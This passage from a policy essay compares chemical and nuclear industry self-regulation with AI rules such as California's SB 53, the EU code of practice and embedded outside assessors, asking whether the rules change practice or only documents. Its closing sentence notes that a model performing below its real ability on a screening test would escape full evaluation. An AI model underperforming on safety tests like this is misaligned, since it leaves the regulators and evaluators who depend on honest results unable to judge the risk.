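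The accident and pollution results may both be right. An explosion damages a company's own plant, so managers have a strong reason to use what they learn from other members about preventing one. Pollution mostly harms other people, so the incentive is weaker. If that is the explanation, sharing good practice helps companies that already want to improve, but others need something stronger.

### Paper compliance

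King and Lenox suspect that some companies adopted the codes only symbolically. A company might join, appoint a coordinator and send in its annual form while its plants ran as before. Membership would make this decoupling harder to detect, because careful and careless companies would have the same certificate.

Slow improvement isn't always a sign of decoupling, though. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but set no minimum amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. It would have followed its policy exactly, with hardly any effect on the hazard. An inspector who only compares conduct with policy would catch a company that ignored its policy but pass this one.

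| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a company | A visiting team | The company itself |
| What they assess | How the plant runs | Progress in adopting the codes |
| Who learns of a bad result | Every other chief executive | The trade association |
| What a bad result can lead to | Dearer insurance, or a report to the regulator | An offer of help |

Both schemes relied on peer pressure, and leading chemical executives did pressure laggards at industry meetings. But embarrassing a competitor is hard when the only evidence about its plants is a form it filled in itself. INPO's executives had a grade from people who had spent two weeks at the plant, and they knew that the NRC could close it.

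King and Lenox think sanctions from well-informed outsiders may be the crucial difference. They also point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them, which would make cooperation easier. There are few AI companies too, but they compete fiercely.

Responsible Care began requiring its members to obtain third-party certification in 2005, but this did not obviously improve the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. These results are in tension with Andrew King's argument, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry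 Self-Regulation?*, that successful schemes often use third parties to check compliance. King also cites a federal report that credits his research with helping Responsible Care. But he lists the threat of outside punishment as another condition of success, and certification alone does not supply that threat.

The NRC may now be testing the effect of reducing outside pressure. According to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, it plans to inspect power plants less, on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture is very strong. If that culture depends partly on fear of the NRC, the plan could weaken it.

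Pressure can also work quickly when somebody has full authority. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy wrote the rules for a new safety system, SUBSAFE, without waiting for its safety culture to mature. This took 54 days, not counting the work of bringing every submarine up to the new rules. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years. By 2011, it had not lost one that SUBSAFE had certified. Many other things about submarines also improved in those decades, so SUBSAFE may not be the only reason for the better record.

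### What the new AI rules require

California's SB 53 is the first American law aimed at frontier safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) explains. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

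A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages its internal use of the models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. It must also give its risk staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

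The law also requires the company to follow its own framework, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. That makes one form of decoupling illegal. If Larch promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and then skips the test, the state's attorney general can sue. But Larch writes the framework itself, and if it promises only to "consider" such tests, the state has much less to enforce. The maximum fine is also less than one day's revenue for the smallest company subject to it.

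An earlier draft of the law was stricter. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators responded to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Without the audits, the law looks more like Responsible Care than INPO, although it has a penalty.

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code offers one way to comply with them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to writing a safety framework, assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, deciding whether those risks are acceptable before releasing a model, and reporting serious incidents. A company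 that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

The EU's rules have applied since August 2, 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission could begin enforcing them only a year later. For models already on the market, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, so a large company could face a far larger fine than in California.

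### Have practices changed, or only documents?

Companies have at least changed their written frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It also found that these frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

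There is much less evidence that outside pressure changes practices. Meta is the best candidate for such a change, since its outside tests and fuller framework came within a few months of SB 53 taking effect. But Meta was also trying to regain its place among the leading developers, and customers may have wanted the tests. A deadline can also fail to change practices. xAI signed the European safety chapter, yet reviewers still found nothing linking its thresholds to its releases.

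OpenAI's extra monitoring of its training runs, the clearest recent change in practice at any of these companies, followed an outside test rather than a legal deadline. This is one case, but it is more like the California inspections than a disclosure law, because an outsider found a specific fault for the company to fix.

SB 53 is unlikely to change the leading developers much. Its preamble says that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, and that the law aims to make their reports consistent and sufficient. For these companies, the law mainly makes it harder to abandon the practice.

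The law may even give companies a reason to promise less, because a company that can be sued for breaking its framework faces less legal risk if the framework is vague. I know of no evidence, though, that this is why several leading companies weakened their promises to pause. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law at least makes such changes visible.

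Better evidence would come from inside the companies. A researcher could compare the dates of safety tests with the dates of releases before and after a rule took effect, and count how often a bad result delayed a release. If the frameworks grew longer while the tests still took three days and never delayed a release, the rule would have changed only the documents.

### Does Mistral show that European rules don't work?

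Mistral, the leading European AI company, came last in the July 2026 safety index, behind every American and Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute called this result "European dissonance". Because Mistral is based in Paris, its ranking suggests that strong regional rules are not enough to produce good safety practices.

That refutes the simplest version of the claim. Rules alone are evidently not enough, even when a company has signed the code, as Mistral did. But the index can't show whether fines work, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce anything.

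A company's headquarters is also a poor guide to which rules it faces. The EU's rules cover models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based, so they apply to Anthropic and OpenAI too. The strictest duties depend on how advanced a model is, so a European company with weaker models may have fewer of them than an American one. Mistral could also have shown regulators documents it hasn't published.

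Comparing companies that signed the safety chapter with those that didn't is a little more informative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but they led the index before the code existed. Among the other six companies, the two that signed, xAI and Mistral, average 0.49 out of 4, and the four not on the European Commission's list average 0.89. Six companies are too few to show that signing makes a company worse, but signing, much like joining Responsible Care, is a poor guide to what a company does.

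### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 two AI companies gave outsiders longer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff much the same access as employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

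OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

These arrangements provide the outside scrutiny that Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s. METR works at both companies, so it can notice when one has solved a problem that the other still has, as INPO's borrowed inspectors do. But the limits on publication could matter a good deal. Readers of METR's October review, for example, had to take its word for the evidence that Anthropic withheld. And when new models appear every few months, a long delay in publishing could leave the public reading about a model that the company has already replaced.

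Comparing these assessors to bank examiners overstates their power. Bank examiners work for a government that can restrict or close a bank, whereas these assessors come by invitation and their main power is to publish. At Peach Bottom, INPO's complaints counted for more because the NRC could shut the plant. The companies that most need assessors are the least likely to invite them, and neither announcement affects xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral.

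Congress could supply the missing authority. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
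| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining INPO's access with the NRC's authority, and it would reach companies that never volunteered. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and a company on Larch's quarterly schedule would release six models in that time.

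### The case against early, uniform rules

Cost is the most common objection. If a proper testing programme costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. Large companies might welcome such a rule because it would get rid of smaller rivals. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly, the state's legislators first added a revenue threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups.

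The California inspections partly answer this objection, since they did no detectable harm to quite small firms. But those firms only had to obey existing rules, and a new testing programme could cost much more. INPO's funding is a better answer, because members pay according to how many reactors they own, so a company with one reactor gets a full inspection without paying for a whole institute. AI companies could share the cost of testing similarly. Exempting small companies is riskier, because 20 people with a dangerous model can do as much harm as 2,000. SB 53's preamble acknowledges that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

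Another objection is that rules encourage companies to meet requirements on paper without becoming safer. A company that must produce a 60-page framework will hire someone to write it who could have been running tests. This objection is hard to dismiss because the later studies of Responsible Care found no clear improvement even at certified companies. But INPO inspects plants without a checklist, and the California inspectors reduced injuries while enforcing ordinary regulations. The danger seems greatest when the regulator sees only documents. It would be smaller if the regulator could visit, choose a recent release, and ask to see the test results and the messages in which people decided how to respond.

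The objection I find most persuasive is that nobody yet knows what good tests look like. If a 2023 law had listed specific hacking tests, companies would now have to run tests that their models pass easily. Rules can also create lock-in. If every company has to use the same flawed test, they will all miss the same hazard, and the firms that sell the test will lobby to keep it.

Waiting can also be dangerous, as offshore drilling shows. When the *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in 2010, US federal regulations had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, because the rules had not kept up with deepwater technology. British regulators had addressed this problem by requiring each operator to write a "safety case" that identified its own rig's hazards and showed how it would control them. The American oil industry's trade association opposed a similar rule for years. According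 to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the US government adopted one only after the explosion, almost two decades after Britain.

A safety case can change as tests improve because it doesn't fix the method in advance. SB 53 has some of this flexibility, since companies must review their frameworks every year and a state department must advise annually on whether the law's definitions are out of date. But judging a company's safety case takes expertise that governments often can't afford. INPO solved that problem by paying industry salaries.

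Path dependence is also a reason to apply rules early. If a rule applied before Larch's first release, like Boston's ventilation rule for new nail salons, Larch would not yet have habits to undo.

Requirements can start early without burdening every developer equally. A regulator could require a cheap screening test of everyone and reserve the expensive work for models that come close to a dangerous threshold. A start-up would then spend little if its model was weak, but would have to do the full work if its model was dangerous, whatever its revenue. The scheme would depend heavily on the screening test, because a model that performed below its real ability on that test would escape the expensive work.
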